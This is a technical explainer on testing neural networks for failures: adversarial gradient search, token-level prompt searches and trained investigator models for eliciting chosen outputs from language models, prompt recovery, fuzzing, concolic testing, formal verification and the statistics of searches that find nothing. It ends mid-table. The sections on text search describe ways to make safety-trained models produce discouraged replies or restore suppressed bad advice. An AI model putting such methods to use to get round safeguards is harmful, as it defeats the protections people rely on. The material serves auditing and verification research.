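The predicted gain is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|). This prediction is exact for a linear score, but in a curved network the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the basic idea as taking an ordinary gradient step and then moving the result back into the permitted region. A common version with signed steps works like this:

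1. Start from a random point at which every input is within ε of its original value in x₀.
2. Calculate the gradient and take a step of size α: y = x + α · sign(∇m(x)).
3. If a value in y is more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. Also keep it within the valid range, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel.
4. Run the network on the result. If the margin is above 0, this is a counterexample. Otherwise return to step 2.
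5. After a fixed number of steps, restart from another random point.

Steps 2 and 3 together compute x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇m(x_t))). The method has "descent" in its name because many testers minimise a loss, such as −m, instead of maximising m.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, an input needs four steps to get from its original value to the limit and eight to cross the whole range. If α is much smaller, the search may run out of steps before inputs can reach the limit. If α is 2ε, every step moves each input to one limit or the other, and the search can jump back and forth without settling. Restarts help when the margin has several local maxima. Ten restarts of 40 steps take about as much computation as 800 plain runs, a quarter of what finite differences need for a single gradient of the 3,072-input network.

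### Why tiny changes can add up

For example, a linear score might have 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and each input might be allowed to change by at most 8/255. The signed-gradient step changes every input by the full 8/255 in the direction that moves the score as intended, so the score changes by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If a tester picks the directions at random, most of the effects cancel. The sum of 3,072 random signs is typically about √3,072 ≈ 55 away from zero, so the score moves by about 55 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. The gradient's effect is 3,072/√3,072 ≈ 55 times larger. A random pattern achieves a tenth of the gradient's effect only if its sum is at least 5.5 standard deviations above the average. This has a probability of about 1.5 in 100 million, which at 10,000 runs per second means an average of one success in nearly two hours.

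Blindly guessing the whole pattern of signs is a poor baseline, though. A tester can find all 3,072 signs in 3,073 runs by changing one input at a time and noting whether the score rises. Compared with this search, the gradient reduces the work by a factor of about 1,500, which is useful but far smaller than its enormous advantage over blind guessing.

The example depends on having many small effects that add up. For weights w, the ratio between the gradient's effect and that of a typical random pattern is

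(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

The ratio equals √d when all the weights have the same size. If the weights follow a bell curve centered on zero, the ratio for 3,072 inputs is about 44. If only one input has a nonzero weight, the ratio is 1, and a random direction is right half the time.

### Does this hold for curved networks?

A network built from steps like max(0, ·) is exactly linear between its kinks, so the example carries over when a change crosses few kinks or when the crossings barely alter the slope. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture that a network classified as a sloth with over 99% confidence. After changes of at most 0.0078 (about 2/255) per pixel, the network classified the picture as a race car, again with over 99% confidence.

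Nagisetty and colleagues compared many search methods on image networks from verification benchmarks, which shows more about how often this works than a single picture can. Each tool had 600 seconds per task, and a failure counted as 1,200 seconds. The tools could change each input by up to 0.2, over six times the limit in the example above, which makes errors easier to find.

| Method | Total penalised time | Most failures this allows |
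|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (several attacks in combination) | 17,459 s | 14 |
| CGDTest (gradient) | 18,476 s | 15 |
| Repeated signed-gradient steps | 23,121 s | 19 |
| One signed-gradient step | 43,221 s | 36 |
| Genetic search | 703,212 s | 586 |
| Random fuzzing | 734,822 s | 612 |

Random fuzzing scored 780,000 seconds on each of two harder kinds of error, which corresponds to failing all 650 tasks. If the first comparison also had 650 tasks, a single signed step succeeded on at least 614 of them, and random fuzzing on between 38 and 75. The networks were therefore close enough to linear for one step to work nearly every time. But recalculating the gradient cut the total time almost in half, so the networks' curvature also mattered.

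One of the harder errors required the network to rank the correct category exactly second. CGDTest took 143,011 seconds on this error, and genetic search took 735,509. Most of the other gradient tools couldn't express the condition. Nagisetty and colleagues developed CGDTest themselves, but the gap between gradient and random search also appears in tools other people built.

A search can only raise the margin. Calling its result an error assumes that such a small change can't alter what the picture shows. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a classifier of handwritten digits trained on the results of gradient searches. It took much larger changes to the image to alter this classifier's answer, and some of these turned a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by deleting part of its loop, so the new answer was correct.

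The essay also describes an experiment in which gradient search on similarly trained networks found changes to photographs that altered people's answers as well as the networks'. Random changes of the same size did not affect people's answers. The directions that gradient search finds can therefore be meaningful rather than quirks of one network.

Some systems that contain a neural network, such as an agent that moves through a simulated world, have no usable end-to-end gradient. Kohli and colleagues tested such agents with a gradient-free optimiser and with a second model that learned to predict which situations would cause failures. These methods found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find. Some agents that performed as well as people on average in a navigation task failed to find the goal in surprisingly simple mazes.

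### Searching for text

A tester can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but can only replace a token with a different one. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Even trying every prompt that differs from a given 20-token prompt in only one token would take about a million runs.

The gradient can help choose among them because the model's first step converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Let e_u be the embedding of the current token u, e_v that of a possible replacement v, and g the gradient with respect to the numbers at that position. The estimated effect of the substitution is

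(e_v − e_u) · g

One backpropagation gives g for every position, and a single multiplication of tables then gives all million estimates. They are rough, because the jump from one embedding to another is not a small step, so the search uses them only to make a shortlist:

1. Run the model on the current prompt and calculate the gradient at each position.
2. Estimate the effect of every substitution and keep the most promising ones.
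3. Run the model on some of these and measure their real effect.
4. Keep the best prompt and return to step 1.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) studies how changes disturb a model, using a shortlist of 50 tokens per position and accepting a replacement only if a real run confirms the effect. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses 128 tokens per position and tries 64 substitutions in each round. A round requires one backpropagation plus the runs that check the candidates, as *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) explains. With 64 candidates, the gradient accounts for only a few percent of the computation.

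*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* used the search to audit models that were meant not to give bad advice on sports and finance in normal use. It tested whether any 20-token system prompt could bring that behaviour back. The search found such prompts for models based on Gemma and OLMo. On Qwen, it found only explicit requests for bad advice, which the researchers had already tried by hand.

### Auditing a model for specified outputs

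Jones and colleagues tested how often gradient search can find a prompt that makes a model produce a given text. They took 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens and searched for prompts of two to eight tokens, running each method five times per comment. They didn't allow the prompt to share tokens with the output, because otherwise it could have contained the comment and an instruction to repeat it.

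ARCA changes one token at a time. The older AutoPrompt estimates the effect of a replacement from the gradient at the current token, whereas ARCA averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens. This makes the estimates less dependent on one point that may be far from the best replacement. A third method, GBDA, searches over mixtures of tokens and picks real tokens at the end.

On three-token outputs, every method failed more than half the time. Some of these outputs may be impossible for the model to produce, so Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates using only those that at least one run had produced. On this measure, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-2, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. The output was fixed in this test, so ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt came entirely from averaging the gradients.

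The results for names were closer. When the target was the name of a US senator, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-2, and AutoPrompt succeeded 58% of the time. With only lowercase tokens in the prompt, the rates fell to 55% and 30%. Some prompts revealed factual errors. For example, GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas.

An audit can also specify a property of the output instead of its exact words, but the search may then find outputs that score highly only because the measure of that property is flawed. When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to score toxicity, the search found non-toxic text that the network rated as toxic. They switched to a simpler method that scores each token separately.

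### Recovering the exact prompt

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) addresses a stricter task, finding the exact prompt that someone used. It assumes that the tester knows the scores the model gave to possible output tokens. The method, SODA, starts with an equal mixture of all tokens at every position and uses the gradient to adjust the mixtures. In each iteration, it also runs the model on the token with the greatest weight at each position and stops if the resulting scores match the known ones. Periodic resets help it escape from local minima.

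They tried 1,000 random prompts of each length, with up to 100,000 iterations per prompt. These are the percentages that SODA recovered exactly:

| Model | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 100 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 100 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0 |

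Across all ten prompt lengths, SODA recovered 79.5% of the prompts for the smallest model, about four times as many as the next-best method. There are about 8 × 10³² possible seven-token prompts, far too many to guess, but unlike with guard C, a near miss helps with the next attempt. Near misses soon stop helping as prompts get longer. A full search on the Qwen model took about 25 minutes per prompt.

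Recovering a prompt depends heavily on how much detail the output includes. In a test on short prompts with 1,000 iterations each, SODA recovered 16.7% of them from 100 tokens of plain output text. It recovered 69.0% when it also had the top token's score at each position, and 94.1% when it had all the scores. Plain text shows only which token scored highest at each position, not how close the other scores were.

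*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the values inside the model instead of its output. Its gradient search also moves through points between tokens, and the method checks candidate tokens by running the model on them before choosing one.

### How much the gradient contributes for text

Random search can come surprisingly close to gradient search for text, though it did far worse for images. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four open models, with the same amount of computation for each method. The task was to make safety-trained models more likely to give a specified reply that their training discourages. For each model, the study ranked the methods on 45 runs and averaged the ranks.

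GCG, a widely used gradient method, had an average rank of about 4.5. RAL, which replaces the gradient with random numbers, had an average rank of about 5. Differences below 1.48 were not statistically significant, so RAL performed roughly as well as GCG.

Comparing RAL with GCG doesn't show whether the gradient helped, because the two also differ in how they choose candidates. PAL is a fairer comparison, since it is the same method as RAL but with the real gradient. Its average rank was about 3, significantly better than RAL's. PAL also ranked significantly better than GCG, although the two differ only slightly in how they sample candidates, and this difference mattered about as much as the gradient did.

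Two other studies had similar results. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), random choices did about as well as gradient guidance on a Qwen model. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaced the exact gradient with a predicted one and got similar success rates.

A likely reason is that a token search tests its candidates by running the network, so it can work even when most of them are poor. Suppose one substitution in 100 improves the score. A round of 64 random candidates then has a 47% chance of including at least one that helps. If the gradient makes good candidates five times as common, or one in 20, that chance only about doubles, to 96%. Token search also changes one position at a time, so it can't add up thousands of small effects in one step, which is what gave the gradient its advantage in the 3,072-input example.

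The ranking of methods also depends on the task. GBDA and PEZ, which search between tokens as SODA does, were among the weaker methods in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison. SODA did best in the study by Skapars and colleagues, but that study targeted smaller models, and SODA succeeded largely on short prompts. However, Ben-Tov and Sharif found nearly the same ranking when they repeated their comparison on models that convert text into embeddings for search engines.

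### Searching with another language model

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck when two or more tokens have to change together. It also tends to produce gibberish, which makes it hard for an auditor to tell what caused the behaviour. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) has 715 tasks for measuring how strongly a method triggers a behaviour and how natural its text is. In 500 of them, the search rewrites one sentence of a short story to make the model predict a different word later in the story. Ten others use models with planted triggers.

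In one story, experts examine a politician's healthcare plan. A gradient search had to change the model's prediction of their verdict from "sound" to "rash". The search inserted a nonsensical sentence ending in "fever headache", which made "rash" more likely, but in the sense of a skin rash. The search met its numerical goal without revealing anything about how the model evaluates plans.

Graham and colleagues found that capable language models write natural text and can succeed when the context contains enough clues to the trigger. But they don't produce the strongest changes, because they can't use the model's internal values. Gradient search can produce stronger changes, but its text is less natural. The team therefore had a language model periodically rewrite the best candidates, which gradient search then refined again. This balanced strength and fluency better than gradient search alone.

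Another approach is to train a language model to do the searching. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) first collects ordinary prompts and the target model's replies, then trains a second model, the investigator, to predict the prompt from the reply. Further training rewards prompts that make the desired reply more likely. This reward alone tends to produce the same strategy repeatedly, such as "repeat after me", so later rounds penalise strategies that the investigator has already found.

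In one test, the investigator tried to get Llama-3.1 8B, an open model, to support each of 3,600 false answers to questions about common misconceptions, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry. The investigator succeeded on 85% of the answers with 25 tries each, and on 93% with 75 tries. An investigator that had completed only the first stage of training reached 82%, so the later stages added little on this measure. Llama-3.1 8B also judged whether each try succeeded, and its mistakes could have raised or lowered all of these figures.

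Li and colleagues did not run a gradient method on this test. They quote success rates for GCG on another task, but warn that these come from a different model and different test data. The effort each method takes is also hard to compare. A trained investigator needs 25 tries for a new target, fewer than the 64 candidates that *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* checked in a single round, but someone has to train it first. An investigator is therefore more attractive for an audit with thousands of targets, while gradient search can start on a single target without training.

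## Classical techniques applied to neural networks

Gradient search and trained investigators can find a bad input, but neither can prove that a network has none. Model checking can prove this for some programs and chips, and researchers have adapted it to neural networks, along with fuzzing and concolic testing. Fuzzing and concolic testing needed the most change because they search for inputs that make the code take new branches, and a network's code takes nearly the same path on every input.

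The usual solution is to treat the values inside the network as branches. In h = max(0, W₁x + b₁), each entry of h comes from one unit, or neuron, which computes a sum z and outputs max(0, z), a function called a ReLU. A unit is on when z is above 0 and off otherwise.

### Fuzzing with a new kind of coverage

DeepXplore (Pei et al., 2017) measures neuron coverage, the share of hidden units that at least one test switches on. It looks for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree, so it can recognise errors without a person labelling every picture. It uses gradients to change a picture so that the networks disagree more and a new unit switches on. Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors with it, including some that would have steered a car into a guard rail. DeepXplore is closer to a gradient search with a bonus for coverage than to a fuzzer like AFL.

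Neuron coverage is also easy to achieve. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a test in which 25 random pictures of handwritten digits brought it close to 100%. If each unit is active for a fifth of all pictures, independently of the others, 25 pictures miss only 0.8²⁵ ≈ 0.4% of the units. A fuzzer that kept only inputs that added coverage would therefore soon stop finding new ones.

Their tool, TensorFuzz, therefore looks at many units together:

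1. Pick a stored input, preferring recent ones.
2. Add random noise to a picture, or insert, delete or replace a character in a text.
3. Run the network and read the values in one layer, often just the final scores.
4. Find the most similar set of values from earlier runs. If the distance to it is above a chosen threshold, store the new input.
5. Report the input if it meets the tester's error condition, and return to step 1.

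In the first experiment, the team trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless formula that could produce "not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0. No picture in the data set triggered the fault. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, while random search failed in all ten, with 100,000 tries per run. As with the flag problem, gradient search has no obvious way to find this fault, because no ordinary number measures how close a result is to being undefined.

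The second experiment compared a classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy rounded to 16 bits, a common way to make networks faster. The two agreed on all 10,000 test pictures. For 70% of the pictures it tried, TensorFuzz found a disagreement by changing each pixel by up to 0.4. Random search found none with the same number of mutations. Odena and Goodfellow didn't try gradient search here, but it would probably work well, because it could push the two highest scores towards a tie, where a small rounding error can change the answer.

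TensorFuzz and random search were also both run for 24 hours on a small language model with ten forbidden words. TensorFuzz made the model produce six of the words, and random search made it produce one.

### Does coverage track errors?

Two groups of researchers later questioned whether neuron coverage has much to do with errors. Li, Ma and colleagues argued in 2019 that inputs which fool a network are so common that a tool searching for them will find them whatever its coverage. On this view, earlier studies had credited coverage for errors that the search itself found. In 2020, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues added a reward for higher neuron coverage to gradient search. The resulting tests exposed fewer errors, looked less natural, and favoured some categories over others.

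Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) support coverage, but their figures in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* fit this criticism. Their tool, DeepConcolic, generates tests to raise neuron coverage, then checks how many of them change the network's answer.

| Pictures | What the tool keeps small | Neuron coverage | Tests that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Change per pixel | 97.6% | 13.9% |
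| Handwritten digits | Number of changed pixels | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | Change per pixel | 85.0% | 0.8% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | Number of changed pixels | 98.6% | 5.6% |

The two rows for the digits have nearly the same coverage, but the share of tests that changed the answer differs by a factor of 26. Four rows are too few to establish how strongly coverage and errors are related, though they do show that coverage above 95% is a poor indicator of how many errors the tests have exposed.

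One reply is that neuron coverage is too weak a measure. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a stricter one. It requires pairs of inputs between which one unit switches on or off, the rest of its layer stays as it was, and a unit in the next layer switches as a result. On ten small digit classifiers, tests that covered 87% to 100% of these cases changed the answer 6% to 19% of the time. But the tool also looked for the smallest possible change to each picture, so Li and colleagues' objection still applies.

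TensorFuzz's comparison with random search is better evidence for coverage, because both methods mutated inputs at random. TensorFuzz used a different coverage measure from the one the critics tested, and its clearest success was on a fault that gave no gradient to follow. Coverage may therefore be worth using where there is no gradient, but the case for it is weak where there is one.

### Concolic testing, one unit at a time

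A tiny network shows how concolic testing carries over. It has one input and two units:

```c
// x is any number from -2 to 2.
h1 = max(0, x);
h2 = max(0, x - 1);
s  = h1 - 2*h2;
if (s > 1.2) reach_error();
```

Each unit can be on or off, which gives four patterns:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Score s | Highest possible s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
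| On | On | 1 to 2 | 2 − x | 1 |
| Off | On | None | | |

Within a pattern, the score is a linear function of the input, even in larger networks. Once a tester fixes the table D of active units, the earlier two-layer network computes s = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which contains no max. The conditions that keep each unit on or off are also linear. The tester can therefore search for an input that follows the pattern and reaches the error by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. Standard solvers do this quickly.

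Solving all four linear programs would prove that this network's error line is unreachable. But n hidden units give up to 2ⁿ patterns, so the number of linear programs can grow exponentially, as the number of paths does in path explosion. The smallest of the ten digit classifiers has 152 hidden units and so up to 6 × 10⁴⁵ patterns.

DeepConcolic doesn't try to cover them all. To raise neuron coverage, it works like this:

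1. Among the units that no test has switched on, choose the one that came closest to switching on, and the test in which it did.
2. Write a linear program in which the earlier layers keep that test's pattern and the chosen unit is on.
3. Solve it for the smallest change to the picture.
4. Run the network on the result, and keep the new picture if it is close enough to a known one.

DeepConcolic generates its tests first and only then checks which of them changed the network's answer. Starting from a single digit, it reached 97.6% neuron coverage, compared with at most 82.7% for DeepXplore. But DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a time limit of 12 hours.

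In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues report that solving one linear program took 0.5 to 0.9 seconds on a laptop, for networks with up to 378 hidden units. Their stricter measure is based on pairs of units in neighbouring layers, and the largest of these networks has about 23,000 such pairs in its hidden layers alone. Covering them would take nearly five hours at one linear program per pair.

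For larger networks, the team therefore replaced the linear program with gradient search. They applied it to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (values set by training), and between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests changed the classifier's answer. Gradient search can miss inputs that exist, whereas a linear program solver is guaranteed to find a solution if there is one.

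### Concolic testing of transformers

Transformers are harder because their attention layers multiply input-dependent values and apply exponentials. In *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, Hong, Yu and colleagues handle the exponentials by concretisation, which replaces the argument of each exponential with its value from the current run. Their tester chooses the next branch by estimating how much the units involved influence the network's answer.

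The tester ran on two transformers that classify small pictures of clothing, with a limit of one hour per picture. On the first, which has 8,747 parameters, it changed the answer for 67 of 100 pictures by altering a single pixel, taking 17 minutes on average for each success. When it instead tried branches in the order they appeared, it succeeded on 65. On the second, which has 103,795 parameters, it succeeded on 8 of 29 pictures, compared with 11 when it took branches in order. Formulas for the last layers could exceed a gigabyte.

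Concolic testing also had limited success on a much smaller network. Hong and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 678 parameters, allowing half an hour per picture and changes to at most eight pixels. Their tester changed the classifier's answer for 39 of 99 pictures. DeepConcolic changed it for 94 of 100, but altered the pictures heavily. When DeepConcolic had to keep the change to each pixel small, it succeeded once in 100 attempts.

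Hong and colleagues didn't run a gradient search for comparison. At ten milliseconds per step, an hour would allow 360,000 gradient steps on one picture. Gradient search is poorly suited to changing only one pixel, though, because its greatest advantage comes from adding up thousands of small effects. Concolic testing may therefore be useful for finding errors that depend on a few inputs in a small network, but these results are no reason to prefer it elsewhere.

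### Why exact verification is hard

A network that classifies one picture has no memory, so a verifier only has to show that no input in a given range produces a bad score. It doesn't need an invariant that holds from step to step.

Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this exactly. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. It first allows values that violate h = max(0, z), then corrects them one unit at a time. If a unit's values keep violating the rule, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, with the unit on or off. The worst-case running time is still exponential, and Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete.

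The proof has two parts. The first shows that if a bad input exists, its pattern of active units is enough to confirm this quickly by solving one linear program. The second shows that a network can encode any logical formula. Each true-or-false unknown becomes an input between 0 and 1, and a condition such as "a or b or not c" becomes the unit max(0, c − a − b). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 otherwise.

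The encoding also has to rule out values between 0 and 1, which a narrower version of the two-unit network does. The expression max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − ½) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be 0 forces x to be 0 or 1. A verifier that was always fast could therefore also solve every logical formula quickly.

### Bounds on each unit

Most verifiers now compute exact answers only when necessary. They first over-approximate the network by calculating an upper bound on the score. If the bound is below the error threshold, the network is safe.

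The simplest bound treats each unit separately. In the two-unit network, h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, so s = h1 − 2·h2 is at most 2. This is above the error threshold of 1.2, so the bound does not rule out an error. The bound is loose because it combines h1 = 2 with h2 = 0, although x = 2 makes h2 equal to 1.

Linear bounds keep track of how each unit depends on the input. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

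a·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope a from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the bent curve. For the first unit, l = −2 and u = 2, so h1 ≤ (x + 2)/2. For the second, h2 ≥ a(x − 1). Together they give

s ≤ (x + 2)/2 − 2a(x − 1).

With a = 0, the right-hand side reaches 2 at x = 2, which is no improvement. With a = ¼, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.5 for every input, which is the best any slope can give.

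Verifying a large network involves choosing thousands of slopes, and each affects the final bound smoothly. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts them by gradient search to tighten the bound. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so a poor search can't produce a false proof.

### Branch and bound

The bound of 1.5 is still above 1.2, so the verifier splits the problem. It considers the two states of the first unit separately:

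- If the first unit is off, x is at most 0. The second unit must then be off too, and s = 0.
- If the first unit is on, x lies between 0 and 2 and h1 is exactly x. With a = ½, the bound becomes s ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1.

Both results are below 1.2, so the error line is unreachable. The proof needed two cases instead of the four required to check every pattern. If a case had failed, the verifier would have split it again on the second unit.

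This method, called branch and bound, resembles abstraction and refinement in model checking because both add detail only where the proof fails. In the worst case it must check all 2ⁿ patterns, but a good bound can rule out many of them at once. Verifiers can also split the range of an input instead of a unit, which works best when a network has few inputs.

### Searching first, then proving

Suppose the guard in the two-unit network were s > 0.9. A gradient search from x = 0.5 would increase x and soon reach a counterexample such as x = 0.95, without computing bounds or splitting into cases. With the original guard, the same search would approach but never exceed a score of 1, which wouldn't prove that no counterexample exists. It therefore makes sense to search for a counterexample first and attempt a proof only if the search fails.

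A yearly competition provides a way to measure how much each part contributes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 3,373 tasks in its regular track. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds per task for a small text classifier to an average of 20 minutes for VGG16. These are the three best tools and a deliberately simple one:

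| Tool | Place | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 (59%) | 1,182 (35%) | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 (58%) | 1,161 (34%) | 92% |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 (47%) | 1,093 (32%) | 79% |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 (16%) | 1,007 (30%) | 46% |

SuperSimple runs projected gradient descent, then calculates linear bounds and tightens them by adjusting their slopes, without splitting the problem into cases. All its counterexamples come from the gradient search. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, although it ran without a graphics processor and took part in only 17 benchmarks, while the winner took part in 24. Gradient search is therefore enough to find most of the counterexamples that any tool can find, but most of the proofs need branch and bound.

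The gap is widest on 200 tasks with image classifiers for 100 kinds of object. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 tasks safe and SuperSimple proved none. This is partly because the designers had removed pictures that a basic linear bound could settle.

Other tools also combine search with proof. NNV tries a fixed number of sample inputs before calculating bounds, and Agate runs a search and a proof at the same time. SobolBox searches without gradients, mostly by sampling inputs and improving the best ones. It found 355 counterexamples in the 11 benchmarks it entered.

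Counterexamples are easy to check, so the organisers ran the network on each one. This exposed a last-minute bug in Agate that made its counterexamples invalid. Agate had 955 incorrect results and scored zero. Vibecheck came second, and its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### How far verification has come

The competition still includes ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. Faster hardware accounts for some of this progress, but no computer could check all 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units one by one.

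The 94% total overstates how well verification works on larger networks. Nearly a third of the tasks, 1,080, come from a single benchmark of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. On a benchmark of 60 difficult image tasks, α,β-CROWN solved 38, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11. Benchmark designers also choose tasks for their difficulty, so the shares don't measure how often ordinary networks are safe.

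Training can make a network easier to verify, but usually makes it less accurate. The 60 difficult tasks come from six networks trained this way. One of these networks classified 57% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. For 35% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 8/255. Across all six networks, 5% of 60,000 checks timed out after 1,000 seconds, and the share reached 14% for one network.

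The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some networks in the competition have more than 60 million parameters but only two or five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input range into small pieces. VGG16 is the largest, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but in some of its tasks only a single pixel can change.

### The distance to language models

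The competition's two vision transformers are tiny, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers, and three attention heads each. Their designers shrank them on purpose and replaced one standard operation with another that is easier to verify. The tasks allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255.

Llama-3.1 8B, the model the investigators tested, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these transformers. Some open models have around a trillion parameters, 13 million times as many as that transformer. Faster computers alone would not close this gap, because bounds usually get looser from one layer to the next, and large models have many layers.

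The text benchmark avoids this problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. The language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The verifier then checks only the small classifier that takes these 30 numbers as input. The proof covers every point in a box around several rewordings of a sentence, but another rewording may fall outside the box.

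A language model that generates text is even harder to verify, because it runs once for every token and takes its earlier output as input each time. Verifying a 100-token answer means following 100 runs of the network, each of which can produce any of tens of thousands of tokens.

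## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing

Nobody can yet verify a large language model, so a tester who finds no error in one has only a failed search to go on. How much a failed search is worth depends on the method:

| Search that found no error | What follows |
|---|---|
| Completed proof by a model checker or network verifier | No permitted input reaches the error |
| Bounded model checking up to k steps | No run of at most k steps reaches the error |
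| n independent random tests | With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in n such inputs cause the error |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | An estimate, often too low, of the chance that the next input reveals something new |
| Gradient search | Nothing, unless similar searches usually succeed when an error exists |

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a share p of all inputs, and a tester picks n inputs at random. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

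(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If p were above this limit, the chance of at least one test failing would have been more than 95%. The chance that p is below the limit also depends on how common such failures are in similar programs, so it may not be 95%.

Doctors use the same rule for complications they haven't seen yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for groups of more than 30 patients. After 300 operations without a particular complication, its true rate could still be as high as 1%.

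For guard A, a tester would need 3 × 2³² clean tests, or about 12.9 billion, to bring the limit down to the true failure rate. Running them would take 15 days, the same time random guessing needs for a 95% chance of passing the guard.

The limit applies only to inputs picked in the same way as the tests. Guard C would pass as many random tests as a tester could run, and it is true that random inputs hardly ever trigger it, but someone who already knows a matching y can trigger it at will. Rare failures can also add up under heavy use. After a billion clean tests, a service that handles ten billion similar requests a day could still fail 30 times a day.

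### Why the rule fails for guided search

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that each has the same chance of failing. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks both assumptions because it builds new inputs from earlier ones. As a result, the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search, a problem that *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls adaptive bias.

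Suppose a program, like the "bad!" program, checks its input one character at a time and crashes only on one particular text of 100 characters. Replacing a random character with a random value has a 1 in 25,600 chance of matching the next character, so the fuzzer needs about 2.56 million tries on average. After 2.5 million tries without a crash, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1.2 in a million. But by then the fuzzer has probably matched nearly all the characters. Once it has matched 99, each try has a 1 in 25,600 chance of causing the crash, over 30 times the rule's limit.

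The restarts of a gradient search can be independent, but the rule then limits the share of starting points from which the search reaches a counterexample. If 1,000 random starting points lead to none, that share is below about 0.3%. There may still be a counterexample that the search almost never reaches.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species in a forest remain unseen. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistics to fuzzing. Each test input corresponds to an animal, and the path it takes through the program is its species. An input that crashes the program belongs to a different species from one that doesn't.

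The most useful species are the singletons, which have turned up exactly once. If a random input takes path i with probability pᵢ, the chance that the first n inputs miss this path and the next one takes it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that exactly one of the first n inputs takes it is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. For a rare path, the second chance is almost exactly n times the first. Adding up all the paths gives the Good-Turing estimate:

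chance that the next input takes a new path ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of singletons. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of paths not yet seen as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice.

Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library:

| Time | Inputs | Singletons | Seen twice | Chance that the next input is new | Estimated share of paths found |
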